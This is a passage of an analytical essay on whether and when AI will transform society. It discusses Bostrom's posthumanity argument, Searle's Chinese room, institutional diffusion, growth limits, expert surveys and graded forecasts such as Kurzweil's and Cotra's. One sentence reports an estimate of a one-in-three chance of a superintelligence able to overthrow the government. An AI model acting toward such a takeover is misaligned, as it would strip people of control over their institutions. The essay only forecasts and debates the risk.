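Slow progress on real research tasks would badly damage the strong position, but it might only delay the change that weak transformationalists expect. Fisher and Severini take the weak position from Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, an essay that discusses Vinge's forecast but covers much more than AI. It asks what could happen to the human species over very long periods, and sorts the answers into four families:

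- **Extinction.** Humanity dies out and leaves no successor.
- **Recurrent collapse.** Civilization falls and recovers again and again, without ever getting far beyond its present level.
- **Plateau.** Technology levels off permanently, either now or somewhat above where it stands today.
- **Posthumanity.** Technology changes the basic conditions of human life.

Bostrom counts a society as posthuman if it has more than a trillion people, a life expectancy above 500 years, or a large share of people whose mental abilities are far above the current human maximum. Near-complete control over what most people perceive, making psychological suffering rare, or any other change of similar size would also qualify. A society could therefore become posthuman without any change to human nature. Bostrom admits this definition is vague and arbitrary.

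It also sets a much higher bar than "profound change". Language and agriculture changed human life enormously, but people remained within what he calls the human condition. They would presumably remain within it after an AI revolution on the scale of electricity. The weak position therefore covers two quite different predictions, and someone can accept that AI will bring profound change while doubting that it will take people beyond the human condition.

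Bostrom argues mostly by elimination. He finds recurrent collapse and a permanent plateau unlikely, which leaves extinction and posthumanity, and he gives no probability for posthumanity itself. He takes extinction very seriously, citing the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who put its chances of surviving this century at no better than even. He adds, though, that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. So his argument supports the claim that humanity will not stay as it is, but he is much less reassuring than the word "likely" suggests about whether it will end up posthuman or extinct.

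### The two conditions

Bostrom's argument requires less than the two conditions Fisher and Severini draw from it, which are that current trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible. The central claim in his text, the Technological Completion Conjecture, is that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture doesn't depend on a particular growth rate, only on research continuing at some pace.

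On this reasoning, priorities affect the order of discoveries more than which discoveries are eventually made. If nobody funds a technology now, general improvements in instruments and knowledge will keep making it easier to develop, until a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false, because some possible technology might be too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop it. He also points out that people may not use a capability they have.

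Superintelligence isn't necessary either, because much longer lives would satisfy Bostrom's definition without it. Fisher and Severini's second condition matters only for the narrower claim that AI will bring the change. That claim is harder to defend than Bostrom's, which could still be true if biotechnology or nanotechnology brought the change instead.

### Slow progress, collapse and stopping short

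Suppose machines must become a thousand times better, by some measure, before they transform society, and that they currently improve by 7% a year. At a steady 7%, this takes about a century. If progress slows so that performance eventually rises with the square of time, it takes about 900 years. If machines improve by the same absolute amount every year, it takes more than 14,000 years.

All three paths reach the same endpoint, so they differ little on a scale of tens of thousands of years, but they are very different for anyone making plans. The difference shrinks when less improvement is needed. If machines need only a tenfold improvement, exponential growth takes 34 years and linear growth about 130. Evidence of how capable AI already is therefore supports the weak position more directly than evidence about the shape of its growth does.

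Delay can also affect which outcome humanity reaches. Suppose that each century brings an 8% chance of a posthuman future and a 2% chance of extinction, so that posthumanity comes first in 80% of cases. If slower research cuts the 8% to 2%, the two outcomes become equally likely. However, Bostrom expects the worst dangers to come from new technology, so slower research would probably reduce the risk of extinction as well.

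Complete stagnation would defeat the argument. Bostrom thinks it would be a strange coincidence if humanity had reached its final condition just now, in a period of exceptionally rapid change. He does extrapolate an exponential trend, estimating that the world would be almost 50 times richer in 2100 if the growth of the previous half-century continued. That requires growth of more than 4% a year, while 3% would make the world about 16 times richer. But his case against permanent stagnation doesn't depend on either number, and the linear productivity growth that Philippon found isn't stagnation. When people doubt that a technology will ever arrive, Bostrom asks whether they mean in 50 years, in 200 or in 10,000, and many of the doubts turn out to be about timing.

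Collapse is a lesser threat than it seems, provided people survive it. Every collapse in history has been local, and other societies carried on. Survivors of a global collapse could probably rebuild, although without the most accessible coal and oil. For civilization to keep collapsing forever, the cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced society, too weak to kill everyone, and impossible for any of those societies to overcome. If each cycle had even a 5% chance of being the last, the pattern would have only about an 8% chance of continuing past 50 cycles.

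The possibility that progress stops just short of a transformation is harder to dismiss. Bostrom considers three possible causes. He finds nothing in the laws of physics that would rule out a posthuman society. Technical difficulty is a more plausible cause, but if every step is achievable, difficulty only delays the transformation. Progress would stop permanently only if the remaining technologies were so complex, and so intolerant of faults, that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety mechanisms can make complex systems more dangerous, because every addition creates new ways to fail. Lanier thought software had run into a similar barrier.

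Bostrom replies that such barriers would have to block every route to posthumanity, which seems unlikely. This is a good defence of his own claim but not of weak transformationalism about AI, which fails if the route through AI is blocked.

The third possible cause is that people decide to stop. They would have to enforce that decision on every country and every secret laboratory for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom adds that the means of enforcement, such as worldwide surveillance or control over what people want, might themselves transform human life. This seems too convenient, because if any sufficiently large change counts as posthuman, then so do many ways of preventing a posthuman future. He concedes that a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance could hold a plateau for a long time. Even a ban that lasted only 200 years, which hardly matters on his timescale,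 would mean that no one now alive would see a posthuman future.

### Whether machines can be intelligent

Human-level intelligence is physically possible, since human brains have it. The feasibility premise is that something other than a brain can have it too. Fisher and Severini name Searle and another philosopher, Colin McGinn, as the skeptics who denied this most directly, arguing that intelligence emerges only from biology.

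Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, is a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. His conclusion was narrower than Fisher and Severini suggest. He thought an artificial machine could think if it reproduced whatever in brains produces thought, and he denied only that the right software would be sufficient.

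In 1989, McGinn proposed that the human mind may be unable to grasp how brains give rise to consciousness, even though the explanation is natural. If so, nobody could design a conscious machine from first principles or be sure they had made one. This would prevent people from explaining consciousness, but not necessarily from producing it. Evolution produced conscious brains without a theory, and AI developers already train systems whose inner workings they only partly understand.

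Neither argument much weakens a prediction about society. The room in Searle's story gives perfect answers, so a company that sent its documents there would get good translations, and its human translators would lose the work, whether or not the man inside understood the text. Bostrom makes the same point about uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a human brain in detail and run a copy of it as software. Anyone with enough computers could duplicate a skilled worker in minutes or hours, and the effect on the economy would be enormous even if the copies had no inner experience. Whether they had any would matter a great deal morally, since they might soon outnumber everyone else.

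This reply assumes that a machine without understanding can do the work. But some work may require understanding, and its absence would then eventually show in the results. Fisher and Severini suggest that machines may never fully overcome the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out what is relevant in a situation without checking an endless list of things that aren't. Unlike Searle's argument, theirs is about performance, so AI's record can count for or against it.

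The results of 2026 are strong evidence against it, at least in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams describes as perhaps the most famous open problem of all. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude has since cut it to 76,000 lines.

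A checked proof is correct whether or not the system that found it understands anything. Finding a proof also requires picking a few useful ideas from a vast number of useless ones, which is what the frame problem gives reason to doubt machines can do. Whether such a machine is really intelligent has become a dispute about the word, with little bearing on how such machines will affect mathematicians' jobs.

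The results don't show that machines can do everything people can. Patel, who hosts a podcast where AI researchers debate these questions, quotes Toby Ord as saying there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Kapoor and colleagues found a clearer failure when they gave AI agents open-ended research to do and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected their papers. This is evidence about the systems of 2026 and doesn't point to any barrier in principle. Still, a defender of the weak position can't yet claim that AI has matched people at choosing what to work on, which is much of what researchers, managers and politicians do.

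### Change at the speed of institutions

Even a very capable machine changes society only when people use it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor split this process into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns a method into a product, and adoption is the decision to use the product. Diffusion is the product's wider spread through the economy as organizations restructure around it. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion.

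Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites survey figures from 2024, when about 40% of American adults were using generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The slides give the resulting gain in labour productivity as 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which assumes that AI made those hours 25% more productive. Usage has certainly grown since, so the numbers are out of date, but they still illustrate the important gap between having tried a tool and relying on it.

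Slow adoption can hold back the technology too. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which it can't do in places where nobody uses it yet. Self-driving cars took decades partly because companies needed experience on real roads to make the cars safe, but nobody would let the cars on those roads until they were fairly safe. Electrification was slow for a different reason. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the building and the work around many small motors.

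Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, and they expect people and organizations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. So they reject one of the two conditions in Fisher and Severini's version of the weak argument but still predict profound change. The smaller of the two weak predictions doesn't require superintelligence, only AI that is good enough at enough kinds of work to be worth reorganizing around.

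They don't claim that progress ends there, and they decline to guess what follows. They write that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial society, but would have wasted time trying to predict electricity or computers.

*The missing quadrant* places this view on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society and one for how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Technological determinists, in one corner, see the power and ignore the obstacles. They include many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to keep people safe. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues put themselves in the corner for people who take both the power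 and the obstacles seriously, and have founded a research organization, STABL, to work from that position.

Technological determinists would answer that a superintelligence could overcome these obstacles, perhaps by running new companies that had no old habits to change. This reply is stronger for AI research than for medicine. AI companies already rely heavily on AI for their own research, where the same people build and use the tools and no regulator has to approve the results. Drug companies would still have to wait for clinical trials. Rapid change in software could easily coincide with slow change in medicine, in which case an average speed for society as a whole would describe neither.

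If institutions set the pace of change, they can also alter it. Kapoor and colleagues ask, for example, whether computer simulation could replace some drug testing. The claim that change will take decades is therefore partly a forecast of political decisions that nobody has made yet, so it is less certain than the claim that change will come.

### Radical change without explosive growth

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much more enthusiastic about AI, published *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* in 2023. The paper accepts that an intelligence explosion is coming and that science will speed up. It rejects only the further claim that the world economy will grow by 30% a year, as Davidson and others have suggested it might.

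The case rests partly on diminishing returns, as described by bottleneck models, and partly on what people want to buy. A pizzeria might get more efficient as it makes more pizza, and put its profits into making still more. But its customers eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza are not much help in making those. Rapid growth in one business after another therefore doesn't produce runaway growth in the whole economy. Time also limits how much people can consume. The comedian Jay Leno owns far more cars than most people could afford, but he has only 24 hours a day to drive them.

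The argument about consumption is weaker than the one about diminishing returns. Most people are far from having Leno's problem, and average world income would have to rise several times over to reach the American level. Satiety could eventually slow growth, but it is a poor reason to doubt that growth can be very fast for a decade or two.

The essay's more useful point is that ordinary growth is already radical if it lasts. At 3.5% a year, the world economy would be about 31 times its present size in a century. The historian Ian Morris, whom the Foundation for American Innovation essay quotes, says that nobody could reach that size by inflating today's economy "with a bike pump", because there aren't enough of the resources we now use. Growth of 30% a year would multiply output about 14-fold in ten years, and growth of 3.5% would do the same in 76, so expecting slower growth is no reason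 to expect the world to stay familiar.

The essay predicts an intermediate outcome in which AI would raise productivity as earlier general-purpose technologies did, through a series of S-curves that together produce faster but temporary growth. This can still have lasting effects. Thirty years of growth at 6% instead of 3% would leave the economy 2.4 times as large as it would otherwise have been, even if growth then returned to its old rate.

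### Putting dates on it

An obvious complaint about the weak position is that it's too easy to hold. "AI will probably change society profoundly in the long term" is compatible with anything that happens in the next 50 years, so it is of little help to a government deciding how many radiologists to train.

Bostrom partly answers this by arguing that predictions don't always get worse with distance. We may be able to predict that a journey will be over after five hours without being able to tell where the traveller will be after one. An undated forecast can also rule things out. Someone who accepts his argument shouldn't, for example, plan nuclear waste storage on the assumption that the world will stay much as it is for 10,000 years. But few decisions require planning that far ahead. The traveller example also depends on knowing how long the journey takes, which an undated forecast leaves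 out.

Past predictions explain why a cautious forecaster might avoid giving dates. Bostrom observes in a footnote that the expected arrival of the singularity had receded by about one year per year. In 1965, Good expected it before 2000. Vinge, in 1993, expected it within 30 years, and Kurzweil, in 2005, expected it by 2045. Leaving out the date avoids this kind of error but makes the forecast nearly useless.

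The better remedy is to keep the uncertainty and attach it to dates. Patel and the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil both did this in November 2026, in different ways. Patel now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said this was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's results in mathematics, which he thinks carry over to AI research. An AI company can use any trick that makes training cheaper, even if nobody can explain it, whereas mathematicians care most about understanding, so a machine that only settles conjectures doesn't give them much of what they want. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still rejects the idea that present systems could automate all white-collar work, because they lack basic abilities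 to learn. He gives a date without a probability, so if it passed without such AI, nobody could say exactly how wrong he was.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil put the probability of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and that his median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, put the probability of such an explosion above 50%. Erdil is skeptical of a feedback loop that runs on a fixed stock of computing power, but he still expects profound change, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that civilization needs a plan either way.

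Erdil's two figures fit together reasonably well. If full automation had the same chance of arriving every year, with a median of 2040, it would have about a 14% chance of arriving within three years. In the debate, he gave the software feedback loop a 10% to 20% chance over the same period. A median as early as 2040 also implies far more confidence than economic history alone would justify. Philippon's historical estimate gave a new era of productivity at most a 22% chance within 25 years. All of these people could sign the same statement about profound long-term change if it gave no dates, even though they disagree widely about when that change will come.

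Dated probabilities can be scored, often with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Williams mentions a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. The forecasters scored 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible score of 1, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

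The result of one question is weak evidence, however, because events with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in every 43 tries. The outcome in 2029 won't settle the argument either. Suppose someone trusts Erdil and Kokotajlo equally today, and takes their probabilities of an intelligence explosion by then as 20% and 50%. If none has happened, this person should be 62% confident in Erdil's view, and if one has, 71% confident in Kokotajlo's.

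Scoring also requires people to agree on what happened. Patel summarizes the debate as whether AI will exceed every human expert, while Erdil spoke of something like ten years of progress in six months, and either could happen without the other. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports another estimate with a deadline. The head of the Alignment Research Center sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development. An overthrow would be hard to overlook, but without one, people could still argue over whether a system had the ability and never used it.

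Smaller predictions with earlier dates are more useful here. By the end of 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in the same year. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as the median outcome and haven't put probabilities on it, but they too have tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. It would be sensible to track the share of working hours in which people use AI, because a jump from a few per cent to more than half within two or three years would be very hard to reconcile with a transformation that takes decades.

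## How far ahead technology can be forecast

People can later score a forecast that includes dates, but the dates don't show that anyone can forecast technology decades ahead. Both transformationalist positions assume that someone can. The strong position requires today's pattern of growth to continue, and the weak one requires at least the broad direction of technology to be predictable.

### Trends and laws

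In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict that growth scientifically, because anyone who knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. Popper thought that calculating machines could not predict their own future results either.

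This argument works well against forecasts of what people will discover, but it is weaker against forecasts of how much a technology will improve, because those don't require anyone to know the discoveries in advance. Farmer and Lafond could forecast the cost of solar panels without knowing how engineers would cut it.

Such forecasts depend on trends, and Popper also objected to relying on those. He distinguished trends from laws, which hold wherever their conditions are met. A trend is a fact about a particular time and place, and it lasts only as long as the circumstances behind it. He gave the example of population growth, which he said could persist for centuries and then change within a decade. Von Foerster and colleagues published their doomsday formula three years later, and the world population growth rate peaked in the same decade.

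Popper accepted extrapolating a trend when the forecaster could state the conditions it depended on. Wright's law includes such a condition, since it makes falling costs depend on rising production. So does Bostrom's claim that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research effectively stops. The cosmic version of Kurzweil's law is much closer to what Popper criticized, because Kurzweil expects it to hold from just after the Big Bang to the far future.

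The systems theorist Graeme Donald Snooks has accused Kurzweil of historicism. According to Fisher and Severini, Snooks argued in a 2020 book chapter that the transformationalists' models could not support their conclusions, and that a more dynamic model was needed to explain the long-run patterns. The charge of historicism comes from Popper, but Snooks does not share Popper's conclusion. He wants a better theory of human and cosmic history, and had earlier published a book called *The Laws of History*, so Popper would presumably have objected to his work as well as Kurzweil's.

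### Stopping at ten years

Boden's doubts are more practical. Fisher and Severini report that the last chapter of her *Artificial Intelligence: A Very Short Introduction* (2018) is about the singularity, and that most of it covers obstacles she thinks the singularity's advocates misunderstand. They describe strong skeptics like her as believing either that long-range forecasts are meaningless or that short- and medium-term ones deserve priority. The second belief doesn't require the first, since someone could find a forecast for 2060 meaningful and still prefer to work on next year's problems. And skeptics who doubt because the obstacles are large are themselves forecasting that people will take a long time to overcome them.

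Acemoglu did make a forecast, but stopped at ten years. His *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from an existing estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and another that using it would be worthwhile for about 23% of those within ten years. Together these give 4.6%. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. He thought this was probably too high because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, so he cut it to less than 0.53%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate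 of the GDP gain, which also reflects extra investment, as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years.

Acemoglu's arithmetic is fine, but his ten-year estimate still depends on a forecast of AI. His inputs describe early generative AI tools, so the result assumes that AI stays roughly that useful for a decade. If AI became worth using for half of all tasks and cut their cost by 30%, the same formula would give a gain of 15%. He also left out AI's long-run effect on research because he doubted that anyone could forecast it. That is defensible for a ten-year estimate, but the transformationalists' case depends on faster research, so an estimate that omits it is weak evidence against them.

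*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, lists the four channels through which Daron Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity. One is the creation of new tasks for people, which adds nothing to his main estimate. Asking where such tasks would come from in later remarks to MIT, he answered, "I don't think we know those yet". He has also argued that when nobody can say clearly what a good outcome is, AI has to learn from what people do and so won't do better than they do. AI's mathematical results of 2026 don't refute this, because a computer can check a proof, which makes the good outcome clear. But they show how far AI can get in such cases, and his estimate left little room for that.

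The usual reply to these skeptics is that nobody can avoid forecasting. Bostrom wrote in his 2009 essay that people's assumptions about humanity's future shape public policy even when nobody examines them. For example, someone who starts work at 22 today will draw a pension from about 2070. Officials who decline to forecast AI still have to calculate pension contributions, and they will normally assume that people in 2070 work much as they do now. That assumption is itself a forecast for 44 years ahead, and it is oddly confident because it gives no probability to any other outcome.

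The reply is convincing against anyone who treats the lack of a forecast as a reason to expect little change, but it doesn't show that an explicit forecast would be more accurate. A strong skeptic could also choose plans that work tolerably in several futures, such as a pension rule that adjusts automatically to the share of people in work. This requires listing possible futures without assigning them probabilities. However, somebody still has to decide how much to spend on protection against each one, which is hard without any view of how likely it is.

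### Surveys of experts

Many forecasters have turned to surveys instead of relying on their own extrapolations. Müller and Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people: participants in one conference on the philosophy of AI and two on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living AI researchers. Of these, 170 (31%) responded.

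Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median respondent gave this a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. These medians exclude respondents who answered "never" (4% at the 50% level and 16.5% at the 90% level). Counting those answers as very late dates would move the 90% median past 2075.

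The research group AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with one from 2016. In 2023 the researchers contacted everyone who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people took part. The researchers asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the machines.

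*Year by which AI researchers expected a 50% chance of machines outperforming people (number of answers in brackets)*

| Survey | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 2061 (259) | 2138 (97) |
| 2022 | 17% | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) |
| 2023 | 15% | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) |

The years come from averaging the respondents' probability curves, so they are not medians in the usual sense. The forecast for when AI could do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years over the next 14 months, which included the launch of ChatGPT.

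The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to survey the same people repeatedly. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April–May 2026 round and gives no response rate.

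The panel defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

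It would be easy to report that experts expect AGI by 2050, but the date depends on AGI arriving this century at all. Multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (Medians don't combine exactly, so this is approximate.)

Another question from the panel is closer to what a weak transformationalist predicts. Experts gave AI on average a 35% chance of being as important by 2040 as a "technology of the century" such as electricity, a 24% chance of matching a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and an 11% chance of being comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity within 14 years. Among people who answered both times, the experts raised their average rating slightly after the summer of 2025, and the superforecasters raised theirs by about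 twice as much.

### Whether the surveys only repeat the singularity argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom relied on surveys, including the one he ran with Müller, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Fisher and Severini object that this brought the singularity argument back without acknowledging it. People who answer a survey about human-level AI probably already take the subject seriously. Most of the people invited didn't reply, and about 68% of the responses came from conferences that the pollsters had helped to run. Fisher and Severini add that singularity ideas were widespread among AI researchers at the time, so the survey may have turned those ideas into numbers that looked scientific.

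Bostrom claimed less than this suggests. He wrote that human-level AI had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and might also arrive much later, and he warned about small samples and selection bias. The survey's own results can still be used to test the objection.

The AGI conference group, whose members were the most committed to the idea of AGI, gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median was 2048 for the philosophy group, which included many critics of AI, and 2050 for the 100 most cited researchers. The AGI group and the most cited researchers differed much more on the chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level, with medians of 90% and 50%.

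Müller and Bostrom tried to check whether skeptics had avoided their survey. They pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two came from highly cited researchers, who expected human-level AI earlier than the rest of their group. The third came from a participant in the philosophy conference, whose date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 55 years later than that group's median. Three answers are too few to show whether skeptics were underrepresented. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

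The AI Impacts surveys are a better check, because Grace and colleagues took their sample from publication lists, paid participants $50 and said in the invitation only that the topic was the future of AI progress. Fewer than 8% of participants said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. This wider group still gave 2047 as the date for machines to do every task, though this definition was much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's. They gave a median probability of 60% that machines would become vastly better than people within 30 years of that point, which was closer to the answer from the most cited researchers of 2013 than to the AGI group's. Selection therefore did affect the earlier results, mainly by exaggerating how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI.

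There is also reason to doubt that singularity ideas dominated the field. Müller and Bostrom reproduce a poll from a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary. Of 123 respondents asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and 41% said never. Fisher and Severini themselves quote the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who observed in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers were deeply skeptical of Kurzweil's kind of optimism.

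Wider samples can't rule out that singularity ideas have since spread through the whole profession. They also make it unclear whose answers should count if the people who have thought hard about the question are suspect because they have an ideology, and the rest have hardly thought about it.

### What the wording does

The wording of the questions affects survey results more than the selection of respondents does. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated.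 This may have made them think harder about what would be difficult for machines.

A smaller change in the question format also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. They asked others how likely this was by fixed dates, and their combined answers reached 50% at 34 years.

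Definitions are also easy to mix up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 69-year gap but pairs it with Müller and Bostrom's definition, which only requires machines to match a typical person at most professions. A reader would conclude that experts expect a far less capable machine by 2047 than the one they considered.

The Forecasting Research Institute had a related problem in 2025. It asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid, and presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But panelists who all expect 23% of a future panel to choose "rapid" may be nearly certain that most of the panel won't. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

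One of those critics cites a far more extreme case in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). In a 2023 study, people put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages, and at 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. Grace and colleagues point out that the participants were college-educated members of the public, and people find very small probabilities especially hard to judge, so the study is less relevant to AI researchers' timelines. Surveys of AI researchers do show that most of them take human-level AI this century seriously. But with a 69-year gap in their answers, the surveys are a poor basis for choosing between 2040 and 2110.

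### Graded forecasts

A forecaster's record is better evidence than a survey, and Kurzweil's is unusually long. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail to check. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the account of 2009 into 172 predictions and had two groups of volunteers grade them. In one group, nine people gave grades of true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments and false or weakly false in 46%. The other group was harsher, with 30% true and 57% false. Kurzweil had graded his own predictions twice, counting 102 of 108 correct in one assessment and 127 of 147 in the other.

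The predictions for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 statements, rating them true or weakly true in about 24% of assessments and false or weakly false in 65%. They all agreed that five predictions were false, several of them about virtual reality. The score was clearly lower for a forecast period twice as long, although the statements and most of the graders were also different.

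These percentages are hard to interpret because some predictions were much easier than others. Kurzweil expected intelligent roads for long-distance travel by 2009, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader could mark the ambitious half false and the obvious half true, for a score of 50%. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so the score doesn't correct for this. Timing can also be a matter of luck. Kurzweil expected most meetings and teaching to be remote by 2019, but this happened only temporarily, during the pandemic in 2020.

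Armstrong still thought 30% was much better than chance for claims this specific, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That assessment seems fair, and it counts against the strong position, which depends on Kurzweil's certainty as much as on his sense of where technology is heading.

Forecasts of AI over one year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right or fairly close on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a test of cybersecurity skills. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

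Expertise in a subject seems to help forecasters less than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts with superforecasters on 38 questions from 2022 that had answers by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were equally accurate.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast went wrong unusually fast. She predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and METR's long-run trend implied a little under 20 by the year's end. She set her median at 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecast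 already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Growth was still exponential, but the answer depended on which part of the record she extrapolated. From a starting point of five hours, METR's January doubling times imply 18 hours after a year if the trend since 2019 continues, about 35 hours if the trend since 2023 does, and about 86 if the trend since 2024 does. All three are reasonable readings of the same data, yet after one year the highest is almost five times the lowest. If that gap compounded for three years, it would be about a hundredfold.

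Cotra's revision may have gone too far the other way. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November, five hours would grow to about 50 in a year, which is above the range she had thought likely in January but only half of her new guess. She had warned that the February estimate was noisy, and a single noisy measurement is a risky basis for a new trend.

The expert panel was also too cautious. In the spring of 2026 it expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance was constant, and AI solved one of the problems in 2026.

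### Errors in both directions

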